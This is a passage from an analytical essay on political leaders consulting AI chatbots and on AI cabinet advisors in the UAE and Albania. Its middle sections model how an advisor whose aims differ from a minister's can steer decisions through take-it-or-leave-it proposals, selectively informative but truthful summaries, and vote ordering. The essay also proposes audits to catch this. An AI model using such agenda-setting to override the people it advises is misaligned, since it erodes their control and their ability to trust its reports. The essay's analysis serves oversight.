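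Governments could learn more by running the basic experiment on themselves. An official could record what a minister would decide before she sees the advisor's recommendation. In training exercises, the official could also include some wrong recommendations whose errors the minister could find by reading her papers. After a few hundred decisions, the ministry would know how often she changed her decision to follow good advice and how often to follow bad advice, at least on questions where someone can tell good advice from bad.

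## Presidents and prime ministers who consult chatbots

Experiments rarely include heads of government, but the public accounts of four politicians give some idea of how leaders ask for AI advice and what they do with it. Those habits could easily persist if the advice improved. Nobody had shown that the chatbots these politicians consulted were superhuman at law or politics, so the cases cannot show whether a leader would defer to a much better advisor.

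### Lee Jae-myung and Gemini

At the start of October 2026, South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, which decides whether to bring charges. By custom, the heads of investigative bodies had not attended Cabinet meetings. President Lee Jae-myung had been calling for them to attend since January, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, attended one on 20 October. Opposition politicians said this would undermine the agency's independence, since it might have to investigate ministers or the president himself. Lee's trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office.

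Lee replied the next day with three posts on X. Seoul Shinmun's editorial *제미나이에 국정 묻는 李 대통령, 여론 대응 위태위태하다* (2026) accepted two of them as his usual way of communicating. In one, he wrote that all agency heads attend and that investigators should get no special treatment. In the other, he answered a user who said that seating the two heads in Cabinet would not make prosecutors loyal to him, and agreed that it should not. The editorial objected to the third post, which was headed "I asked Gemini" and reproduced an answer from Google's chatbot, arguing that a president has to persuade the public himself on so serious a matter.

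UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026) reproduces the Korean text of the post. Gemini's answer starts from the constitution, which gives executive power to a government headed by the president. Under the Government Organization Act, he supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies, including the two new ones. The prime minister can also designate heads of important agencies to attend Cabinet and speak. The answer concludes that it would be contradictory for the president to supervise these officials but exclude them from the official meeting where he could do so openly. It also calls the opposing view sophistry and a dangerous idea.

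The post does not include Lee's question. Na Kyung-won, a member of parliament for the opposition People Power Party, accused him of getting a biased answer by asking a biased question. Her colleague Park Soo-young said that he had received a different answer, and that Gemini is well known to give people what they want if they press it. Both remarks are in Segye Ilbo's *이준석 “대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸면 되지 않나” 한동훈 “제미나이 할아버지를 데려와도 안 돼”*. The charge remains unproven because neither could show what Lee had typed, though Lee could have answered it by publishing his question.

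Na posted her own answer from Gemini. It warned that using the president's general power of supervision to justify attendance could damage the political neutrality of the two bodies, and that pressure on individual investigations might be grounds for impeachment. Na then announced that Gemini and ChatGPT both agreed with her, called the attendance an impeachable abuse of power, and demanded that it end immediately. But OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자"* points out that the answer did not say attendance itself was illegal or impeachable.

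The two answers are compatible, because one is mostly about whether the president *may* seat these officials in Cabinet and the other is about whether he *should*. Baek, Kim and Hong found a similar division among the human experts they asked for *李대통령 인용한 AI의 '배석불가는 위헌적 억지'...법조계 물어보니*. Choi Hyun-sun, a professor of public administration, thought the law allowed the officials to attend. The law professor Cha Jin-a agreed that the chair of the Cabinet can have them attend when he thinks it necessary, but said they had no duty or automatic right to be there. She thought the custom of staying away was worth keeping because their presence would weaken trust in investigations.

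Her distinction shows the weak step in the answer Lee posted. A law that allows the president to invite someone does not make it unconstitutional to argue that he shouldn't. Gemini's answer was right about his powers, as far as these experts could tell, but it treated the statute as if it also settled whether he should use them.

Lee's office defended him on Thursday 22 October. Sung Ki-hong, his senior secretary for public relations, said the president had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기* quotes Sung as saying that inviting the agency head reflected Lee's own philosophy and will, and that the Cabinet would not discuss individual cases. Lee wrote that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to make people feel how elementary the critics' mistake was.

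These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If Lee already knew the answer, he was looking for a way to make his point, not checking facts, and "sophistry" is not a legal fact. The defence is still convincing on the main question, because Lee had wanted this arrangement for nine months and Kim had already attended when the post appeared. One opposition politician suggested replacing the president with Gemini, but nothing in the sequence of events suggests that Gemini made the decision.

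### Borrowed authority

A leader who uses a chatbot in this way controls the advice by picking the model, wording the question and deciding whether anyone else sees the answer. An answer he chooses to share can make a choice he has already made look like the finding of a neutral expert. Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* makes a similar point about Lee's post, noting that a published answer can look like a verdict even though Gemini has none of the responsibility of the government's official legal interpreters.

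The power to withhold answers matters more because chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. In an invented example, Gemini supports a leader 80% of the time when his case is good and 30% of the time when it is bad, and each attempt is independent. A citizen who thinks good and bad cases equally likely, and who hears that he asked once and got support, should be about 73% confident that his case is good. If she knows he could have asked five times and published only a favourable answer, she should be only about 55% confident, because he would have had one to publish in over 99% of good cases and 83% of bad ones. If he could also reword the question between attempts, the published answer would be even weaker evidence. There is no evidence that Lee asked more than once, but a citizen reading his post had no way to tell.

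Leaders have always been able to go from lawyer to lawyer until one agreed with them, but that takes time, and any lawyer who disagreed might later say so in public. A chatbot's unwelcome answers stay in the leader's account, where he can delete them.

The authority Lee borrowed from Gemini lasted less than a day, because anyone can ask Gemini and his opponents did. Another member of the opposition told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate, and the leader of the People Power Party said that Gemini had answered that Lee's trials should resume. Each side published the answer that suited it, a public form of selective adherence, and the answers cancelled out. An advisor that only the government could consult would have been harder to rebut, because critics could not have questioned it themselves. So would an advisor with a strong public record, whose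 support would help a leader much more.

### Advice before the decision

The opposite worry arises when a leader consults a chatbot in private before making up his mind. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion. Jacobs's *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots* quotes the questions Kristersson gave as examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

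Questions like these help determine which options a leader considers at all. Suppose a prime minister wants to reduce truancy and asks what other countries have tried. The chatbot lists fines, free breakfasts, mentoring and text messages to parents. He rejects three of them and chooses mentoring. One of his officials knows of a region that got better results by changing its bus timetable, but he never asks her. The list limited his comparison to four policies, even though he turned down three of them. Asking for "the complete opposite" would not have led him to the buses either, since the opposite of fining parents is still a policy about fines.

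Kristersson's habit has some merit. A leader whose aides mostly agree with him may benefit from a source that he can ask to disagree, and newspapers, old friends and party donors also influence what leaders think of. A prime minister's staff can read the same newspapers and dispute their claims, but they may never learn what a chatbot told him. Few people use chatbots for only one purpose. Before taking office, Lee said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. The post about the Cabinet shows him using an answer in an argument, but this earlier habit could have had more effect on what he does as president.

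Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on, Tech.eu reports. Advice about podcasts affects which voters a minister talks to and which interviewers get to question him. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have used no chatbots for ministerial business, according to a reply to a freedom of information request made in April 2026. But both use them outside work, and Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. Ministers can use at work what they learn from a chatbot at home, so a rule that covers only official business will miss some of the influence.

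The most serious reported case concerns Donald Trump. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *TIME* article about his private meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many would celebrate. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

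There is only thin evidence that a chatbot helped to start a military operation, the possibility raised in the title of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). The account of Grok's answer comes from one person, and ABC Color's *Trump consultó a Grok sobre reacción venezolana antes de capturar a Maduro* (2026) notes that *TIME* did not report any recommendation to capture Maduro. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) recalls that Trump had confirmed in October 2025 that he had authorised secret CIA operations in Venezuela, though he would not say whether they aimed to remove Maduro. Trump also raised the idea of a capture himself in his question to Grok. Grok may have reassured him about a plan he was already considering, but nobody who wasn't there can say how much that mattered.

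Trump's reaction afterwards is more worrying than the forecast. A mediocre forecaster would probably also have predicted that some people would celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler. Predicting who would govern Venezuela a year later would have been harder. A leader who takes an advisor's easy successes as signs of genius will trust it too much on hard questions.

Kristersson and Lee apparently chose which chatbot to use. Trump's questions went to a chatbot whose owner was at the meeting, so he may not have chosen it entirely on his own.

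### Control or endorsement

Lee Jung-woo, a journalist at the Korean news agency AJP, asked the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson how to tell whether a president who uses AI is in control or is just endorsing a machine's conclusion. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that the problem exists no matter how powerful the person is, and that the more important someone's decisions are, the more they need to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She did not offer a test for telling the two cases apart.

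This is probably the right answer, though it may look like an evasion. Courts, journalists and opposition parties cannot tell a president who thought for an hour from one who copied the answer, any more than the correspondence chess server can, but they can demand reasons and check them. When the reasons are good, it matters less how he arrived at them. This does not answer Mill's objection, because a president could satisfy every court and journalist with reasons a machine wrote for him, and if he did so every week, the machine would have most of the real authority.

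Bryson was asked whether researching a legal question with a chatbot differs from displaying its answer to win an argument. She said that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder because, even when one names its sources, there is no reason to believe that it generated the answer from them. Readers can still look up the sources and see whether they support the claim. Lee did fairly well by this standard, since he named the chatbot and the post listed the articles of law, which let lawyers dispute the reasoning within a day. But he left out the question he had asked. Bryson mentions a talk in which she showed an AI-generated picture with the prompt and the name of the AI system beside it. If Lee had done the same, anyone could have put his question to Gemini again or tried a more neutral wording.

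When an answer is not easy to find, Bryson asks several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would consult people from different academic backgrounds. This would help a leader who wanted to know the truth, because a mistake in one model might not appear in the others. It would help less if the question were leading, because that may push every model toward the same answer. And the leader could still publish only the answer he liked best.

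She also warned about espionage in sensitive matters. A leader's questions can reveal as much about his plans as his decisions do. In December 2025, for example, a log showing that the American president had asked about capturing Maduro would have been extremely valuable to the government in Caracas. If a leader consulted models from several countries, more companies, under more governments, could see such a question.

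### What remains private

In September 2026 a reporter on Air Force One asked Trump whether he used AI. He said he did, but when asked what for, he replied "I don't wanna tell you that", according to the transcript in The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI For*. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* contrasts this with Lee's openness and gives examples of AI use in Congress. Senator Tommy Tuberville said he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare on long drives. The public learned that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff used AI when text from Claude accidentally appeared in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

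These accounts come from a boast, an interview, a leak, a mistake and a political argument, so they are a poor sample of what leaders do. They probably overstate how often leaders cite chatbots to support their decisions, relative to how often chatbots influence them privately. A leader who wants support for a decision has a reason to publish the answer, while one who got the idea from a chatbot has reason to keep quiet and may not remember where it came from. The Korean affair also gave other leaders a reason to say less, since Lee spent days defending the one answer he disclosed, while Trump had much less trouble after refusing to say anything. Surveys are a better guide than politicians' outrage to what voters thought, but a cautious adviser would still tell the next president not to publish a chat.

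Freedom of information requests can uncover some of what leaders ask chatbots, but only where the law covers the records and the leader used an official account. A stricter rule could require heads of government to keep every question they put to an AI about public business, for release after some years, as many countries already do with Cabinet papers. Historians could then check whether a leader consulted the AI before or after making a decision. The records would still not show which options the AI left out.

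## The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor and the power to set the agenda

A leader who consults a chatbot chooses when and what to ask. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies in the Gulf, the government has announced an AI system that will make a recommendation on every subject that goes to the Cabinet, whether or not a minister wants one. Because voters do not choose the UAE's government, they cannot remove ministers who rely too much on the system, and any check on that reliance has to come from inside the government.

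### From an advisory member to 32 advisors

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, it would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice to the Cabinet, the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, and the council of ministers that reviews policies and laws before the Cabinet sees them. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from Middle East AI News, a newsletter partly written with AI, describes the system as in use on federal boards since January 2026. The newsletter also reported that successful trials with the Cabinet came before the announcement, but gave no results.

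In April 2026 the government's plans for AI went beyond advice. The state news agency WAM (2026) reported that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would assess ministers and heads of agencies over that period on how well and how quickly they adopted it. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic AI platform* (2026) quotes Sheikh Mohammed's post on X that month, which said that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

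The Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September. Its 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommend what to do. According to WAM's report of the meeting, they draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources" and work 24 hours a day to follow up decisions and their implementation. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that they will also connect new subjects to relevant past Cabinet decisions.

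At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", supported by AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The published description could mean software that formats and sends out what ministers have agreed, or a way of settling business between meetings, in which ministers approve a text that the AI has drafted. The second would give the advisor far more influence.

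Two weeks later Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, used an AI platform for the first time in a meeting of its own cabinet, the Executive Council. According to Gulf News' *AI is now helping Abu Dhabi’s Executive Council analyse proposals*, the platform analyses the proposals and summarises every agenda item before the meeting. During the meeting it suggests questions and helps to check facts and propose recommendations. It also prepares the minutes and a list of required actions. Its outputs stay linked to the original papers so that members can trace them.

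At that first meeting the council's chairman, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled, approved a second phase of a neighbourhood improvement programme and an increase in nursery places from about 3,000 to 12,000 by 2029. Both decisions extended existing programmes, and neither newspaper reports what the platform contributed.

Most recently, in late November 2026, the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI. Its targets include training 80,000 federal employees and at least halving the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026). The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run AI agents. Two days later the government named 17 partners for it, and The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem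 as 17 partners join* (2026) describes the platform as managing government processes with little human intervention.

### What the government has not disclosed

The government has not announced who built the models behind the Cabinet AI Advisor. The Emirati newspaper *Emarat Al Youm* (2026) lists the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud business and Cohere among the FedAI partners, but none of the announcements links any of them to the Cabinet's system. In Abu Dhabi, Microsoft and a G42 subsidiary supply the government's cloud, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. That doesn't show who built the advisor's models, because a company can host a platform without building the model that runs on it.

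The government has not published how often ministers follow the recommendations, how often the recommendations are right, or whether ministers must explain rejecting one. It has also not disclosed the list of approved sources or who approves it. Under the November strategy, the government promises to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its work by 90%, but WAM gives no starting figure, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had succeeded. Nothing published shows that the system is superhuman at any part of a minister's job.

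Official reports of Cabinet meetings list what the Cabinet approved but not the votes or the proposals that failed, so a long list of approvals is not evidence that ministers rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations.

In September WAM interviewed three Emirati participants in the AI track of the National Experts Program. All three supported the system and described it as an aid to ministers that would not replace human judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, stressed that it should have clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. The prediction about human judgement came nine days after the launch, so it is a statement of intent. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the deputy prime minister who oversees the agentic AI project, had said the government was building a system that used agentic AI "to shape policies and decisions", according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence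 and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much real authority the ministers keep. But the announced tasks are specific enough for us to ask how much power they would give an advisor whose aims differed from the ministers'. Summarising, shortlisting and following up decisions are ways of setting an agenda, and economists and political scientists have worked out how much an agenda-setter can get from a decider who is diligent and hard to fool.

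### One proposal, take it or leave it

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending stays at some fixed level.

Suppose a minister wants to spend 50 million dirhams a year on flood defences, and the government now spends 10 million. She dislikes overspending as much as underspending, so she judges any figure by its distance from 50 million. The current figure is 40 million away, so she will accept any single proposal up to 90 million. An advisor that wants to spend as much as possible will therefore propose 90 million, or slightly less to be safe, and she will approve it.

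If she wants *m* and the present figure is *q*, which is lower, the most she will accept is

2*m* − *q*.

The advisor can get only 55 million approved when the government already spends 45 million, but 100 million when it spends nothing. A take-it-or-leave-it proposal is therefore most powerful when the current situation is bad, which is also when a government most wants advice.

The minister in this example knows what she wants, understands the proposal and can veto it, yet she spends 40 million more than she wanted.

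A shortlist doesn't solve the problem if the advisor writes it. A decision-maker offered 88, 95 and 130 million will choose 88 and reject the other two. Officials knew this long before AI. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that a bureaucracy puts its preferred policy between two impossible ones, so a president choosing among three options really has only one.

Reporting on the results of past decisions gives the advisor another way to move the limit on what the minister will accept, because that limit depends on what she believes about the present situation. If the existing flood defences are as good as those a 30-million programme would provide, she should refuse anything above 70 million. If the advisor's report makes them look no better than those a 10-million programme would provide, she will accept 90 million. The misleading report lets the advisor raise its proposal by 20 million,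 although neither the defences nor the minister's aims have changed.

### Summaries that contain no false statement

An advisor can also set the agenda by deciding how finely to sort the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge knows how the prosecutor investigates, and the prosecutor must report his findings truthfully. The prosecutor can still get more convictions by choosing which investigation to run.

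The same arithmetic applies to a minister who receives 1,000 proposals and knows that 30% are good. She approves a proposal only if it is at least 50% likely to be good, so with no further information she would approve none. Her advisor can tell which proposals are good, and its goal is to get all 1,000 approved. She knows that it always follows the same rule, recommending every good proposal and three in seven of the bad ones.

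| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not recommended | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Exactly half of the recommended proposals are good, which just meets her standard, so she approves all 600. An advisor that told her everything it knew would get 300 approvals. Her standard of 50% implies that a bad approval hurts her as much as a good one helps, so the 300 bad approvals cancel out the 300 good ones. Her expert advisor has kept its word 1,000 times, but she is no better off than if she had rejected every proposal unread.

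The rule can look reasonable. Suppose the summary of each proposal mentions whether a leading country has already adopted something similar. If that is true of all 300 good proposals and of 300 bad ones, a minister who relies on this line will approve the same 600. Every summary is accurate and links each statement to a source. Abu Dhabi's traceable outputs would let a council member catch an invented fact, but checking a link would not show her that the test was too easy to pass. To find that out, she would have to read the papers the summaries were meant to replace, or check years later how the recommended proposals turned out.

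A stricter standard is the best protection. The share of proposals the advisor can get approved is the share that are good divided by the minister's standard. If 30% are good and she requires a 50% chance that a proposal is good, the advisor can get 60% approved. If she requires 75%, it can get only 40% approved, and of those 400 proposals 300 are good and 100 bad. She is then clearly better off with the advisor than without it. But the standard is hard to keep. She would gain by approving proposals that are 60% likely to be good, so an advisor that expects her to give in has no reason to be more selective.

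Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the advisor keeps to a known rule. This is a demanding assumption for a human but a more realistic one for software, because a government can fix a version of the program and test it. UAE ministers may know the rule their 32 advisors use to decide what to recommend, but the public does not.

### A biased expert without a rule

Often no rule binds the advisor. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who can say anything and has slightly different aims.

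Suppose the right amount to spend on a project could be anything from 0 to 100 million dirhams, with every amount equally likely, and only the advisor knows the figure. It always wants to spend 5 million more than the minister would if she had the same information, and she knows this. If she believed its figures, it would add 5 million to each. If she then subtracted 5 million, it would add 10 million, and so on, until she could learn nothing from an exact figure.

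Some information survives if the advisor speaks vaguely. In the most informative arrangement that gives it no reason to exaggerate, it can send only three messages:

| Message | What it means | What she spends |
|---|---|---|
| Small project | right amount below 13.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Medium project | between 13.3 and 46.7 million | 30 million |
| Large project | above 46.7 million | 73.3 million |

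Suppose the right amount for a project is 46.7 million and the advisor would like her to spend 51.7 million. That is as far from 30 million as from 73.3 million, so the advisor gains nothing by calling a medium project large. If the advisor wanted to spend 25 million more than she did, she could not believe even these vague messages.

This result gives a minister a reason to rubber-stamp the advisor's figures. With the three messages, her spending misses the right amount by about 10 million on average. If she instead committed to signing whatever figure the advisor named, it would name the one it preferred, and she would miss by only 5 million. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that handing a decision to a mildly biased expert is often better than keeping it and asking for advice. A minister who suspects a small bias may therefore be right to sign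 whatever the advisor recommends. But she has to know that the bias is small and will stay small, and outsiders cannot judge either when the model is unpublished and its builder is unnamed.

The same problem can arise in summaries and progress reports. If a follow-up system is biased towards continuing a programme, a minister who knows this will discount its precise estimate of the delay, and may be able to trust it only on whether the programme is on track or late. This limit applies only to information she cannot check. If the system reports the length of a flood wall, she can send somebody to measure it.

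### The order of the votes

These three models have a single decider. In a committee, whoever sets the order of business has a further power, which Richard McKelvey (1976) examined in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control*.

Suppose three ministers have money for only one project and rank the candidates like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
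|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | hospital | railway | housing |
| Minister B | railway | housing | hospital |
| Minister C | housing | hospital | railway |

By two votes to one, the hospital beats the railway, the railway beats the housing, and the housing beats the hospital. No project beats both of the others, so whichever one enters last wins, even though every minister votes honestly. An advisor that wants the hospital puts the railway against the housing first. The railway wins that vote, then loses to the hospital. An advisor that wants the housing starts with the hospital against the railway.

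McKelvey proved that when choices vary in more than one respect, such as how much to spend and where, somebody who controls the order of majority votes can lead a committee from any starting point to any other, even one that every member likes less. The exceptions are rare cases in which members' preferences balance perfectly. He assumed that members vote for what they prefer at each step without looking ahead, but experienced politicians do look ahead, and they would notice a long chain of odd votes.

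The theorem does not fit well with a meeting where the chairman decides. Published accounts of the UAE Cabinet mention no votes, and those from Abu Dhabi describe Sheikh Khaled approving each measure. The theorem could matter more on the boards of federal bodies and government companies, if those boards vote, since the National Artificial Intelligence System is an advisory member there too.

In any committee that votes, the power to set the agenda also includes reopening past decisions. If the three ministers have chosen the hospital and a report reopens the matter by suggesting housing, they will reverse their choice. The housing scheme then stands until somebody proposes the railway. An advisor that monitors past decisions and flags some for review therefore influences which choices become permanent, even if it never says anything false.

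### Asking for other options

Unlike a voter in a referendum, a minister can send the proposal back and ask for one at 50 million. If she can do this freely, the advisor in Romer and Rosenthal's model loses all its power and she gets exactly what she wants.

If sending a proposal back does cause her delay, extra work or harm to her reputation, the advisor can move the figure away from the one she prefers until she would rather send it back. If the trouble is as bad for her as being 5 million away from her preferred figure, she will accept anything between 45 and 55 million. If it is as bad as being 20 million away, she will accept anything between 30 and 70 million. Her right to ask for other options therefore protects her less the harder it is to use.

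The UAE's arrangements could make it easier or harder for ministers to send a proposal back. A department may need weeks to write a second proposal, while software can write ten in a few minutes. If ministers can question the Cabinet AI Advisor freely, it might have less agenda-setting power than the officials who used to write their papers. But the government is assessing ministers on how quickly they adopt AI and wants to halve the time needed to develop a strategy. The assessment covers changes in their own ministries and, as far as anyone has announced, does not count how often they agree with the Cabinet's advisor. Even so, a minister who keeps sending back the AI's work might reasonably worry about looking like a slow adopter.

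A request for alternatives also goes to the advisor that wrote the original proposal. A minister who knows she wants 50 million can insist on it, but if she doesn't know what a good flood policy looks like, she can only ask for something better, and the advisor may offer 88 million instead of 90 million. She also can't easily learn about an option that appears in none of the approved sources. In Abu Dhabi the platform also supplies questions for the discussion and helps check the facts, so a member who doubts its summary may test it with questions and facts from the same system. To use the right to ask for alternatives well, a minister needs someone besides the advisor who can suggest them.

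### Civil servants have the same power

Human officials already summarise papers, choose options, write minutes and report on progress. The sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. If setting the agenda made an advisor a ruler, permanent civil services would have ruled many countries for a century or more, yet most people do not regard those countries' elected governments as mere formalities. In May 2026, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the UAE's minister of Cabinet affairs, compared an AI agent to an extra employee who does the tasks you set in the way you want, according to the newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026). His ministry was by then running about 140 AI assistants.

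This is a strong argument that the danger isn't new, but it is less reassuring, because governments have spent a long time developing ways to limit officials' power. Ministers bring in their own political advisers, finance ministries challenge other ministries' figures, and legislatures question officials in person. These methods work partly because officials are many people with different interests, who talk to each other and sometimes to journalists.

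Suppose three teams look at each proposal on its way to the Cabinet, and each team catches half of the slanted ones. If the teams err independently, one slanted proposal in eight gets through. If all three rely on the same model and so miss the same proposals, half get through. The UAE has announced AI advice at several stages of this process, including the ministerial council and the Cabinet. It has not said whether the same models serve every stage, or whether the 32 advisors differ enough to correct one another.

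An AI advisor also has some advantages over a department. It has no career to protect, and a government can test it in ways no official would tolerate. Auditors could give it 1,000 old proposals with known results and count how many of the bad ones it recommends, which would expose the lenient rule in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. They would have to choose cases that the model's training data did not cover. They could also give it the same flood proposal priced at 50 million and at 90 million dirhams and compare the two summaries. A Cabinet office independent of the advisor's builders could run these tests every few months and give ministers the results without making any Cabinet paper public.

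## Albania's virtual minister and the question of who controls the advisor

The UAE has not announced who built its Cabinet's AI advisor. Albania has been more open about Diella, an AI system that Prime Minister Edi Rama presented in September 2025 as a minister for public procurement, the state's purchases of goods and services. According to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed the system and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors are pursuing a criminal case against the agency's leaders.

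Nobody has shown Diella to be superhuman at anything, and it does not yet judge tenders. But it is easier in Albania than in the UAE to name the people who could influence such a system and to guess what they might want from it.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Some months later it was given the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. She is now suing the government because her contract covered only the portal assistant, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). In September 2025 the president's decrees appointing the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Vanguardia notes that this minister has no building, staff or budget of its own.

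The software still does clerical work. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes a November 2026 video in which the government used the avatar to report that the software had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped with over 160,000 documents. Users of the latest version can describe what they need in ordinary language, and the program opens the right service and helps prepare the document.

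Rama had promised tenders "100 percent free of corruption", but the system that would deliver them is still a plan. In May 2026 he said construction could begin because local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had approved them, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. In September the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network the project was still in development. Two months later Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him saying the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

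### The agency behind the minister

AKSHI answers directly to the prime minister, according to the Austrian magazine Kosmo. In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime had its director and her deputy placed under house arrest. They allege that agency officials rigged tenders, apparently in return for bribes, for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The investigative journalists' network OCCRP reports claims that some of the bribes arrived in wine boxes filled with cash. It also reports that a technology businessman was kidnapped in August 2025 after his company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Men with a police siren seized him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the criminal group arranged the kidnapping.

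No court has convicted anyone. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and Vanguardia reports no sign that anyone has used the platform for wrongdoing. The alleged scheme needed no AI, only bribes and threats. The case is therefore evidence about who would be in a position to corrupt an AI advisor, not that anyone has done so. Rama argues that Diella would remove human discretion from tenders, but some of that discretion would pass to the people who set up the software, and they work at the agency the suspects ran. Denisa Kele, who teaches computing in Tirana, told the German broadcaster ZDF that in such circumstances the AI minister could become a "well-disguised instrument for abuse".

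In October 2025 Rama told a conference in Berlin, half jokingly, that Diella "is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father". Kosmo dates the remark to the appointment, and adds his joke that Diella had no cousins and so could not practise nepotism. The remark describes the chain of command fairly well, though it isn't evidence of how the software works. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama also gave the avatar the floor in parliament, on the grounds that the decree made it part of his responsibilities.

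Loyalty to the ruler is usually a virtue in an advisor, since a minister needs advice that serves her own aims. But it is a defect in a system that scores tenders, because the system should treat a friend of the prime minister like any other bidder, even if the prime minister would prefer otherwise.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority and published its reasons on 9 November.

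The court found no power that would let it hear the case. It considered three, according to the notice printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers, but it held that the 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also rule on whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that Diella was not an office-holder, whatever the decrees said.

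The court described the virtual minister as an AI program that does not represent a real person and cannot act independently. The rules on who may be a minister therefore did not apply to it, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court added that using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers. Its conditions for official use of AI include a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated (Radio Nacional, 2026). The official who holds the power always remains responsible.

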